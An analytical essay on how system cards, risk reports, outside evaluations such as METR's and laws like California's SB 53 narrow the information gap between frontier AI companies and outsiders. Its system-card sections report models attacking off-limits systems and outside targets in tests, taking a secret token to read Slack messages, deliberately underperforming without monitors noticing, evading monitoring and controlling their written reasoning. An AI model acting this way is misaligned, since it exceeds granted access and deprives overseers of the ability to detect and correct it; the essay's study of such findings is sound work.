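# How far disclosure rules and outside access narrow the information gap between frontier AI companies and everyone else

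## What do people inside frontier AI companies know that outsiders do not?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some laws define the term more precisely, by the computing power a company uses for training and by its revenue. People who work at these companies know a good deal about the models that outsiders don't. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this includes what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development, and how the models performed on the company's own tests. Developers leave much of this unpublished. For training data, at least, they have some legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping the models secure.

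The information gap is the difference between what a developer's staff know about its models and conduct and what a given outsider can learn. The gap is much wider for a newspaper reader than for a researcher with friends at several of the companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares the gap to one in the energy industry, where companies did not fully share with policymakers or the public what they knew about climate impacts.

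### The insider-knowledge argument

For people who want to reduce the risks of AI, the gap bears on a career decision. 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), lists "more information" among the things a safety researcher might gain by joining one, next to stronger models, more computing power, better infrastructure for experiments and stronger collaborators. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice; it substantially revised the guide in August 2024.) The insider-knowledge argument takes that one item and rests the case for joining on it. Set out as premises, it runs:

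1. Outsiders lack certain information about frontier models and the companies that build them.
2. Good safety work needs that information.
3. A job at a frontier developer supplies it.
4. Nothing cheaper supplies it.

According to 80,000 Hours, the drawbacks of working at a frontier AI company include the risk of speeding up dangerous systems, the influence of colleagues and salary on one's judgement, and obligations that outlast the job. Until May 2024, for example, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. If a researcher could learn what insiders know by reading a document or applying to an access programme, she could avoid these drawbacks, and the argument for taking the job to get that information would fail even if its other premises were true.

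Disclosure and outside access therefore weaken different parts of the argument. Once a developer publishes information, outsiders no longer lack it. If the developer instead lets selected outsiders examine it, everyone else may still lack the information, but working there is no longer the only way to get it.

Each of the other two premises, that safety work needs private information and that a job supplies it, could be false on its own. Whether safety work needs private information depends on the work. Public models may be enough for studying how language models come to deceive people in general, but not for finding out whether one company's remedy for deception works on its next model. *Several promising software engineers have asked me: Should I work at a frontier AI lab?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that argues the answer is always no, gives reasons to doubt that a job supplies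 the information. It argues that companies know staff leak, so they will probably keep the most important facts for senior people and restrict access further as the stakes rise. A new employee may also sign an agreement that forbids her to share useful safety findings outside the company. The post makes these points mainly about people who hope to blow the whistle or quietly keep allies informed. They are strong objections to those plans, but weaker objections to a researcher's plan to use what she learns in her work at the company.

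A researcher who takes a job also learns about only one company, and others don't learn from it as they would from a published document. So even if the argument is sound, it gives a researcher a reason to join, but joining adds little to what the field as a whole knows.

Developers, governments and nonprofits have by now set up a fair number of measures that might narrow the gap:

- A system card, also called a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.
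- A risk report is a developer's periodic written argument about how much risk its models pose, including models it has not released.
- A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.
- Disclosure laws, chiefly California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, oblige developers to publish some information and to report some to public authorities.
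- Pre-deployment testing is testing of a model by outsiders before its public release. The main government testers are CAISI (the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute) and UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute).
- Structured access gives chosen outsiders controlled use of a model or its internals, while the developer keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
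- A deep-access evaluation is an outside assessment that draws on internal data, unreleased models or staff interviews as well as on use of the model. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments, published one on Anthropic in November 2026.
- An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works within a developer with access like an employee's.

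Two other terms come up with nearly all of these. Redaction means removing non-public information from a document before publishing it. Internal deployment means that a developer uses a model in its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model to the public.

### An estimate in months

How much disclosure rules and outside access could achieve depends on how much insiders know that outsiders do not. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026) tries to quantify this difference. Its author, Buck Shlegeris, works outside the companies, at the safety research nonprofit Redwood Research.

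He imagines choosing between two sources of information. One is a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now. The other is a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, where he would see the private information that an employee normally sees. He estimates that the two would help him equally to make AI go well if *n* were about two and a half. A larger *n* would mean that the private information was more valuable.

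The figure is an exchange rate between inside knowledge and an early look at public information, not the delay before outsiders learn what insiders know. Some of what employees know never becomes public, so the crystal ball would not show it. But it would show future news from every company and every published paper, most of which an employee has to wait for like anyone else. A secret kept for ten years would add almost nothing to *n* if Shlegeris had no use for it. He also leaves out the other benefits of working at an AI company, such as early use of the newest models in research.

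To reach the number he goes through three areas of knowledge: safety work and company attitudes, what models can do, and algorithms.

He thinks safety work matters most. Employees know much more than he does about how companies train current models to behave well, which problems tend to come up, how the companies deal with them and how they prevent misuse. His central example is character training, which shapes a model's dispositions and manner. The public knows very little about how frontier companies do it. Companies also use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make models more capable, and how they combine the two might matter a good deal for predicting whether a model would scheme, that is, hide its aims from its overseers.

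In the replies to Shlegeris's post, one reader asked why companies guard character training so closely, since it seems less commercially sensitive than methods that raise capability. Another answered that it is already fairly open, because OpenAI writes about its model spec, a statement of how its models should behave, and Anthropic has written about its models' characters and worked on an open implementation. I think both readers have a point only if we separate the aim of character training from the method.

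A spec describes the behaviour a company wants, and an open implementation shows one way to get it, but Shlegeris does not know what the companies actually run on their largest models.

He puts company attitudes in the same category: how an organisation works, how far to trust particular people in it, and whether they would make good decisions under pressure if evidence of misalignment turned up. None of this is secret in the ordinary sense, but outsiders find it hard to assess, and lessons from one company may not apply to another. He has only anecdotes about whether the private information changes minds. Some employees he knows moderately changed their views on misalignment risk after seeing how their company trains its models, while others told him it didn't change their views much.

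Second, Shlegeris says, insiders know about models' capabilities before outsiders do. OpenAI finished the main phase of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and in that time its staff could know that the model was more intelligent than outsiders had reason to expect. By his count, OpenAI also kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months, from November 2023, when the project called Q* already existed, to the release in September 2024. He believes such leads have since shortened because competition pushes companies not to hold back their best models. His recent example is Anthropic's Mythos, which was still unreleased when he wrote, although Anthropic had published evaluation results one month after it began using the model internally.

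The periods of seven months, ten months and one month are only loose evidence that leads have shortened, because they start from different events (the end of a training phase, the known existence of a project, the start of internal use) and the last ends with the publication of test results, while the others end with a release. Shlegeris also notes that insiders are sometimes as surprised as everyone else. The success of ChatGPT surprised the people who had built it, and DeepSeek's v3 model was much better than most people expected, including employees of US companies.

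Algorithms and architecture come last. Shlegeris argues that the closed companies cannot be relying on many large secrets, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind theirs even though the developers of open-weight models have less computing power and worse data. Even a large secret might not matter for safety. He thinks that none of the publicly known changes in architecture since GPT-1 is important for understanding alignment, and that most of what people know about misalignment risk does not depend on such details of training.

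He allows three exceptions. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a training budget between model size and amount of data, before DeepMind published them, and an outsider could have used them to predict progress. He thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before others that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not by itself bring massive gains. OpenAI was also secretive at first about using reinforcement learning on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. All three are now fairly public. He would still like to know how companies train their best reasoning models, because rewarding a good final answer may also shape the written reasoning, and researchers who check that reasoning for signs of trouble need to know how much pressure training has put on it.

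Readers objected most to the open-weight comparison. One called it basically false that open models are close behind. This reader argued that open developers concentrate on coding and agentic tasks, so the gap is much larger elsewhere, and that they have weaker incentives to keep test questions out of the training data. But the same reader agreed that the companies have few important secret techniques, and attributed their lead mostly to computing power. Another reader had the impression that companies have kept many trade secrets from the wider research world, and could not reconcile this with open models being close. Perhaps distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, explains more of their closeness than Shlegeris implies. He concedes in a footnote that it makes open developers' algorithms look closer to the frontier than they are.

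The comparison also measures only secrets that make a model more capable. If a company had found that its models learn to cheat during a certain kind of training, that finding would not show up in the gap between open and closed models. So the comparison supports his low opinion of algorithmic secrets but provides almost no evidence about safety work, the area he thinks matters most.

Even if Shlegeris worked at a frontier AI company, he would not know everything about it, because companies divide information among teams. He guesses that a technical job would close "more than half" of the gap between what an outsider like him knows and what the chief executive knows. Employees also hear rumours about other companies, some of them good. His guess seems to conflict with the forum post's claim that access depends on seniority, but both can be true if the information ordinary employees cannot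 see includes the facts that matter most in a crisis.

### How far to trust the number

Shlegeris says he is not very sure of his conclusion. The median view of the company staff he asked was similar, which is some evidence that he is right, since they have seen the private information and he has not. But he asked people he knows, and he would like someone to do a proper survey.

The number also applies to his own situation, and he is unusually well placed because he hears rumours, talks to company researchers all the time, and occasionally hears what sounds like a leak. For someone without such contacts, *n* would be larger. She would learn more from the job because she starts with less knowledge. She would also learn less from each month of crystal ball, because the ball shows only what she herself would come to know, which would not include the rumours. A graduate student or a legislator's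 adviser might need a ball that reaches much further than two and a half months, though nobody seems to have tried to say how far.

Some replies pointed out weaknesses in the crystal ball comparison. People inside a company may think about and work on an idea for years before the company knows it will succeed, and a crystal ball that sees only a short way ahead would miss much of this. One reader found what insiders think about and work on a much better signal than what researchers post in public. Another said that passive access to a company's information teaches less than running one's own experiments there or asking researchers there about theirs. Being an insider can also be a disadvantage, according to the same discussion, because employees who are sure they hold the secret to some capability may ignore outside research they ought to read.

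Shlegeris warns that two months would contain far more information if AI progress sped up, and there is now some evidence that it has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. According to its conclusions, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. At double speed, two and a half months bring as much progress as five months did before. Across METR's range, the equivalent runs from a little over three months to seven and a half. Not all of this speedup should be added to Shlegeris's estimate, because METR dates the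 faster pace from October 2025 and he was writing in May 2026, when part of the change had already happened.

METR's assessment also offers a rough test of the estimate, since outsiders learned from it something that insiders could already have known. According to Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a well-connected safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The central benchmark estimate in METR's study was 1.9. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, because METR's compares rates of progress whatever their cause. Still, the people who underestimated the pace were among the best-informed outsiders.

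Mowshowitz did not find the result surprising. People at the companies had been saying in public that things were moving fast, and about six weeks earlier Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. He thinks outsiders had most of the information but did not believe it. Surprise among outsiders is therefore not always a sign of secrecy. But he also grants that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the rate had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos, and that the data on unreleased models ruled out that argument. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), reports that Anthropic finished training one of these models in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. The first had therefore existed for at least three months when METR published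 on 5 November, which casts doubt on the claim that companies now release models soon after finishing them.

The official documents had not corrected outsiders' misunderstanding either. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

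If Shlegeris had received his crystal ball in May, a reach of two and a half months would have shown him the news up to about the end of July or the middle of August. He would have needed a reach of five or six months to see METR's findings, and even then he would have seen the conclusions without most of the evidence. This case does not refute his estimate, because *n* is a sort of average over many questions and this is only one of them. METR's finding is also uncertain. Ben Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

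A gap of two and a half months seems a reasonable guess for a well-connected researcher who is choosing what to work on. It is a poor guide to how much outsiders know about what AI systems are doing inside a company, which Shlegeris does not treat as a separate area. He does expect the gap to widen if AI begins to speed up research greatly.

### Five classes of information and four tests

Sorting what insiders know into five classes helps show which part of the gap a given measure closes, which a single number cannot do. A system card might reveal a lot about capabilities but nothing about how managers treat bad news. Three of the classes come from Shlegeris's areas. The fourth is company conduct, split off from safety training because a company can publish a method without revealing anything about the people who decide when to use it. The fifth is internal use and incidents, which are separate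 because of what METR found.

| Class | What it covers | What a safety researcher could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training methods | How a developer trains a model's character, which problems turn up, how it fixes them and how it prevents misuse | Judge which failures are likely and which remedies would add something |
| Capabilities | What models can do, including models still in training | Forecast progress and prepare tests in time |
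| Algorithms | Architectures, training recipes and training data | Forecast progress, and judge how far to trust a model's written reasoning |
| Company conduct | How staff and managers respond to warnings, and whether the company keeps to its safety framework | Decide whom to trust and what to ask of regulators |
| Internal use and incidents | How a developer uses models in its own work, how much they speed it up and what has gone wrong | Judge how fast the risk is growing |

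*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a paper on litigation, lists seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and the people who request evidence from them, including access to the model, data, documentation, usage logs, computing power and infrastructure. A litigant who wants to rerun an analysis needs the computing power as much as the documents. Computing power and infrastructure are also benefits of working at an AI company, but they aren't information, so they belong to a separate argument for taking a job there from the one based on insider knowledge.

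For each class of information, we can ask four questions about any measure. The first is whether it reveals a conclusion, a summary or the underlying data, since a researcher can build on the data in ways that a conclusion does not allow.

To whom does it reveal this? A report that goes to a state office narrows the gap for that office, and for a researcher only if the office passes something on. Wider is not always better here. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of the leading companies, 

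gives one reason: criminals and states already misuse AI systems, and developers may publish less about some risks so as not to help them break safeguards.

The delay in disclosure can be measured from when the public gets a model or from when the company begins to use it. A system card published on release day is prompt by the first measure but may be months late by the second.

Information from outside a company is often misleading, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and may leave out serious risks that aren't obvious. A developer's own account may be accurate, but a reader who has nothing to compare it with has to take it on trust.

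METR's assessment of Anthropic did well on some of these questions and badly on others. It revealed a good deal about internal use within weeks of the period it covered. METR saw most of the data it had asked for, and the public got its main conclusions. But METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepted that they make it harder for others to check METR's work.

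## What do system cards and company risk reports tell the public?

METR's access to Anthropic's data was unusual. For most models, outsiders have to rely on what the developer publishes, and the fullest account is usually the system card. Company staff write it, and it normally comes out with the model's public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, appeared on 3 September, the same day as the model.

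Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is fairly typical. It assesses the model's capabilities and reports tests of its safeguards, effect on users' wellbeing, honesty, safety when acting as an agent, and alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also reports results on three kinds of severe risk: help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, and misalignment where the stakes are high. One card can cover more than one product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with two levels of safeguards.

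System cards vary a lot in length and detail. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones. Cards also change after release. The Astra card's change log has six entries from September alone, and in one of them OpenAI corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured evaluation. Anyone who quotes a card should therefore note the version's date.

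A developer writes its safety framework before it knows how a given model will do. The system card then reports whether the model has reached one of the framework's thresholds. OpenAI's framework defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability, and the Astra card reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it. A framework alone may contain very little evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored developers' frameworks against a list of criteria, quotes one developer that promised to write detailed tests for dangerous capabilities later, before deploying frontier coding models, and that kept the right to raise its thresholds with its board's approval. Its framework didn't mention outside replication of tests, so it scored 0% on that criterion.

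Companies write risk reports as arguments. The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) is a series of numbered claims, first about what to expect of its models given experience with earlier ones and the incentives that training creates, and then about what its alignment tests found. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 covers one model in the same way and adds a claim that the model could not have undermined those tests, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. Because the claims are separate, a critic can accept the test results and still dispute the claim that the tests were sound. But the public gets an edited version of a risk report, which can mislead, as METR found with Anthropic's August report.

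### What the GPT-6 Astra card reveals

The Astra card covers capabilities better than the other four classes of information. OpenAI says that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The card also gives oversight researchers more specific results, from a test of whether OpenAI's models could follow odd instructions about their own chain of thought, such as to alternate upper- and lower-case letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model with this much control over its written reasoning might be able to hide things from people who monitor that reasoning.

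The public got these results on release day. It's hard to tell how long OpenAI's staff had known them. In the section on internal deployment, OpenAI describes restricted use followed by wider use inside the company, but gives no dates.

The card reports many results of safety training but few of its methods. The section on data and training has three short paragraphs, one of them about comparing scores between models. OpenAI says in this section that it trained Astra on diverse datasets, filtered them to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before it answers. A paragraph elsewhere says that alignment training takes the model through a large and varied set of examples of how OpenAI's model spec applies, and teaches it to think through concrete problems such as what common sense requires of an agent. This is too little detail for a researcher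 to repeat the training or work out which step made Astra behave better than Sol.

Some of the best information about training is in the discussion of test results. OpenAI responds to Shlegeris's question about training pressure on a model's written reasoning by saying it is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure from grading the chain of thought. It also reports that Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and says it doesn't yet know why. Outsiders would otherwise lack this useful information. But OpenAI's statement about direct pressure doesn't cover the indirect effect of rewarding good final answers, which also worried Shlegeris, and OpenAI doesn't explain there how it checked for direct pressure.

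Algorithms get the least attention. The section on data and training doesn't give the model's architecture, its size, a list of data sources or the amount of computing power used. OpenAI does say it is "quite confident" that no change of architecture explains Astra's greater control over its reasoning, which rules out one hypothesis for outsiders.

Readers learn about OpenAI's conduct mainly from its own account of its decisions. Earlier OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on difficult hacking problems. OpenAI says it responded with strict controls on training and evaluation, and added more once it realised Astra might reach the Critical level. It encrypted saved versions of the model, extended monitoring to all work in which Astra uses tools, introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, and paused work that did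 not comply. OpenAI says it released Astra, even though the model is harder to monitor than Sol, because its alignment tests suggested that Astra is more likely to respect restrictions. It promises not to accept further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned. It doesn't state the limit there, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept the promise. It also doesn't say who decided to release Astra or whether anyone at the company disagreed. Researchers who want to know how managers would treat bad news can therefore see what they decided in one case, and only the official reasons for it.

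OpenAI simulated internal use by taking 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of Codex, its coding agent, and having both Astra and Sol redo the last step of each with simulated tools. An automated monitor looked for misaligned behaviour and flagged 34 of Astra's attempts as serious, against 73 of Sol's. However, it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. OpenAI describes four of the Astra cases. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

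An outsider could not have learned any of this from the public model, because the tasks came from inside OpenAI. But the figures show what Astra tends to do in a reconstruction of OpenAI's work, not what it did in the real work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated attempts, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

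### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

We need a comparison across companies to tell how typical one card is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest one. It scores companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each piece of information a company discloses adequately. Of the indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects afterwards.

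The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer and xAI. It judged each on its flagship model, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then reply, and their clarifications raised scores by nearly ten points on average.

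The average final score was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The five companies that belong to the industry body Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

Companies disclosed least about training data. They scored 15% on average on information about its size, make-up and availability to outsiders, and eight of the thirteen scored zero. The companies averaged 25% on how people use their models, 26% on computing power and 29% on the models' effects after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. Copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data, and companies may treat computing power as a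 competitive secret. But IBM got all 34 points, so these pressures can't be the whole explanation.

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the two scores are hard to compare because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, a company could once get a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

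The set of companies changed too. Four of the thirteen companies scored in 2025 were new (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), and their scores ranged from 14 to 32. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, and the fall from 2024 would be roughly half as large. Even then, the two averages would not be directly comparable, because the 2024 average included five companies that the team did not score in 2025.

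The 2024 average may also have been unusually high because companies published new information in the reports they wrote for the index that year, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. That drop is a sign that companies were less willing to disclose, and it doesn't depend on how the indicators were written. There is also some direct evidence of companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower, with Mistral down 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while IBM and Writer scored substantially higher.

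Openness probably declined at several large companies, but 18 points is not a reliable measure of the decline. Comparisons between companies within 2025 are safer because all of them were assessed on the same indicators, though six did not write their own reports.

### How much of the index is about safety?

The index measures openness in general, and a safety researcher needs only some of what it covers. Of its hundred indicators, five concern risks and five concern measures against them. An indicator on water use counts as much as one on whether the company tested for risks before release. No indicator covers how much a developer uses its models to speed up its own research, which was the subject of METR's study.

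A few rows from Wan and colleagues show how far an overall score can mislead.

| | IBM | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 95 | 46 | 41 | 35 | 14 | 41 |
| Properties of training data | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Computing power | 100% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| Risks | 100% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 32% |
| Measures against risks | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 37% |

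OpenAI has a lower overall score than Google but scores much higher on risks and mitigations. IBM ranks first in almost every category. But IBM says its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million in total, and researchers can learn little about the dangers of the most capable models from full documentation of one that small. The insider-knowledge argument is about companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose disclosures on risk range from fair to poor.

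A company can also earn a point for disclosing something that outsiders can't check. Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of their models' capabilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers. Wan and colleagues think companies disclose more about capabilities than risks partly for commercial reasons, since good capability scores help sell a model and a published risk might help someone sue.

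Other studies look more closely at safety content, though most cover models outside the frontier companies' main lines. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found that more than 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while more than 80% had nothing on interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked the documents for 14 popular image and video generators for material on child safety. It found that only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and on child sexual abuse material, and that several widely used systems, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no public card at all. A company may have safeguards it hasn't documented, as the paper warns, but outside researchers can't study safeguards they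 don't know about.

These counts show whether a card covers a topic, but not how well. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a quality standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, because such reports often leave out what an outsider would need to judge the tests. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), applied the standard to three frontier model reports from spring 2025. It notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with selected outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, so some of the missing detail already exists in a form that people outside the company can use. There may be good reasons not to publish all of it, since the details of these tests could help someone build a weapon.

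Position papers have also proposed new kinds of card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "Safety Card", a checklist of how a model behaves under realistic misuse. One item is whether anyone retested the model's safety after distillation or further tuning, which matters for open models because other people modify them. Numerical evidence is optional, however, and a developer could tick most of the boxes without giving readers any way to check the answers.

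### Who chooses the tests and the wording?

One objection to system cards is that the company whose model is under examination decides what to test, which results to put first and what to call them. The Astra card shows how much the choice of test matters. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by breaking into a nearby system that is off limits. Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. UK AISI then tried a different scenario, also with difficult hacking problems, in which the model appeared to have been given internet access by accident. When its instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out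 using the internet, this fell to 2 of 500. A reader who saw only OpenAI's test would have seen no substantial attacks by Astra. Because everything happened in simulation, and Astra often suspected this, neither test settles how it would behave in real work.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz describes a change to the threshold at which Anthropic treats a model as a danger for new biological or chemical weapons. The old threshold was whether a model could significantly help people who wanted to build them. Now the model has to be able to stand in for scarce, world-leading experts, which Mowshowitz argues is strictly harder to meet. Anthropic called the change a revision in its safety framework but a clarification in its system card. Mowshowitz thinks the card's description was wrong, and if his account of the change is accurate, he is right. Someone who read only the card could easily have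 missed that the threshold had moved. He could spot it because Anthropic also publishes its framework.

System cards also rely on the developer's earlier assessments. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic bases part of its risk judgement on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. If that assessment understated the risk, the error may carry over to the next model.

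The companies do publish findings that make them look bad. One of the seven points at the top of the Astra card, which OpenAI repeated in a short public summary, is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra, when told to, can deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it, and that it sometimes tries to evade monitoring merely because it knows a monitor is there. If later models become harder to monitor in the same way, OpenAI says, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. This may be the most valuable information in the card for a researcher deciding what to work on. But it doesn't show that OpenAI published every unflattering finding, and readers can't tell from the card what is missing.

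Publishing a claim also creates a record that others can use to hold the company to it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic misquoted a commitment about future models that it had made in the Opus 4.5 card. A few days later it corrected "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" to "all future frontier models", followed by the same condition. The corrected version is narrower, and anyone can compare the two cards to confirm that it matches the original commitment. A change log is less helpful when a company removes something. On 9 September, OpenAI removed a chart from the Astra card's section on how the model reasons about being graded, saying it wanted to reduce confusion. The log records that the chart existed, but a new reader would need a saved copy of the old card to judge whether it was confusing.

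The most important claims are harder to check from public documents. METR's estimate of the speedup in Anthropic's research was consistent with the figure in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, but METR could make that estimate only because Anthropic let it use internal data.

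## What must developers reveal under California's SB 53 and other state laws?

OpenAI, Anthropic and several other developers published safety frameworks and system cards before any American law required them to. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, made part of this practice compulsory from 1 January 2026. Legislators wrote in its findings that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. SB 53 therefore sets a minimum for what developers publish. It also requires them to tell the state confidentially about serious incidents and about the risks of using their models internally.

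### Which companies and which risks

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The most informative duties apply only to large frontier developers.

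Outsiders can't always tell whether a model meets the computing-power threshold, because companies disclose little about how much they use. This hardly matters for OpenAI or Anthropic, which are plainly large frontier developers, but it could matter for a newer company. Legislators seem to have noticed the problem. They asked California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

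Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. Developers don't have to disclose what they know about smaller harms, so the law may be no help to someone who studies how chatbots affect lonely users.

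### What developers owe, and to whom

| What the developer provides | Which developers | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large | The public | At all times, with a yearly review; material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All, with more content from large ones | The public | At or before a model's release |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
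| Critical safety incident report | All | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | All | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

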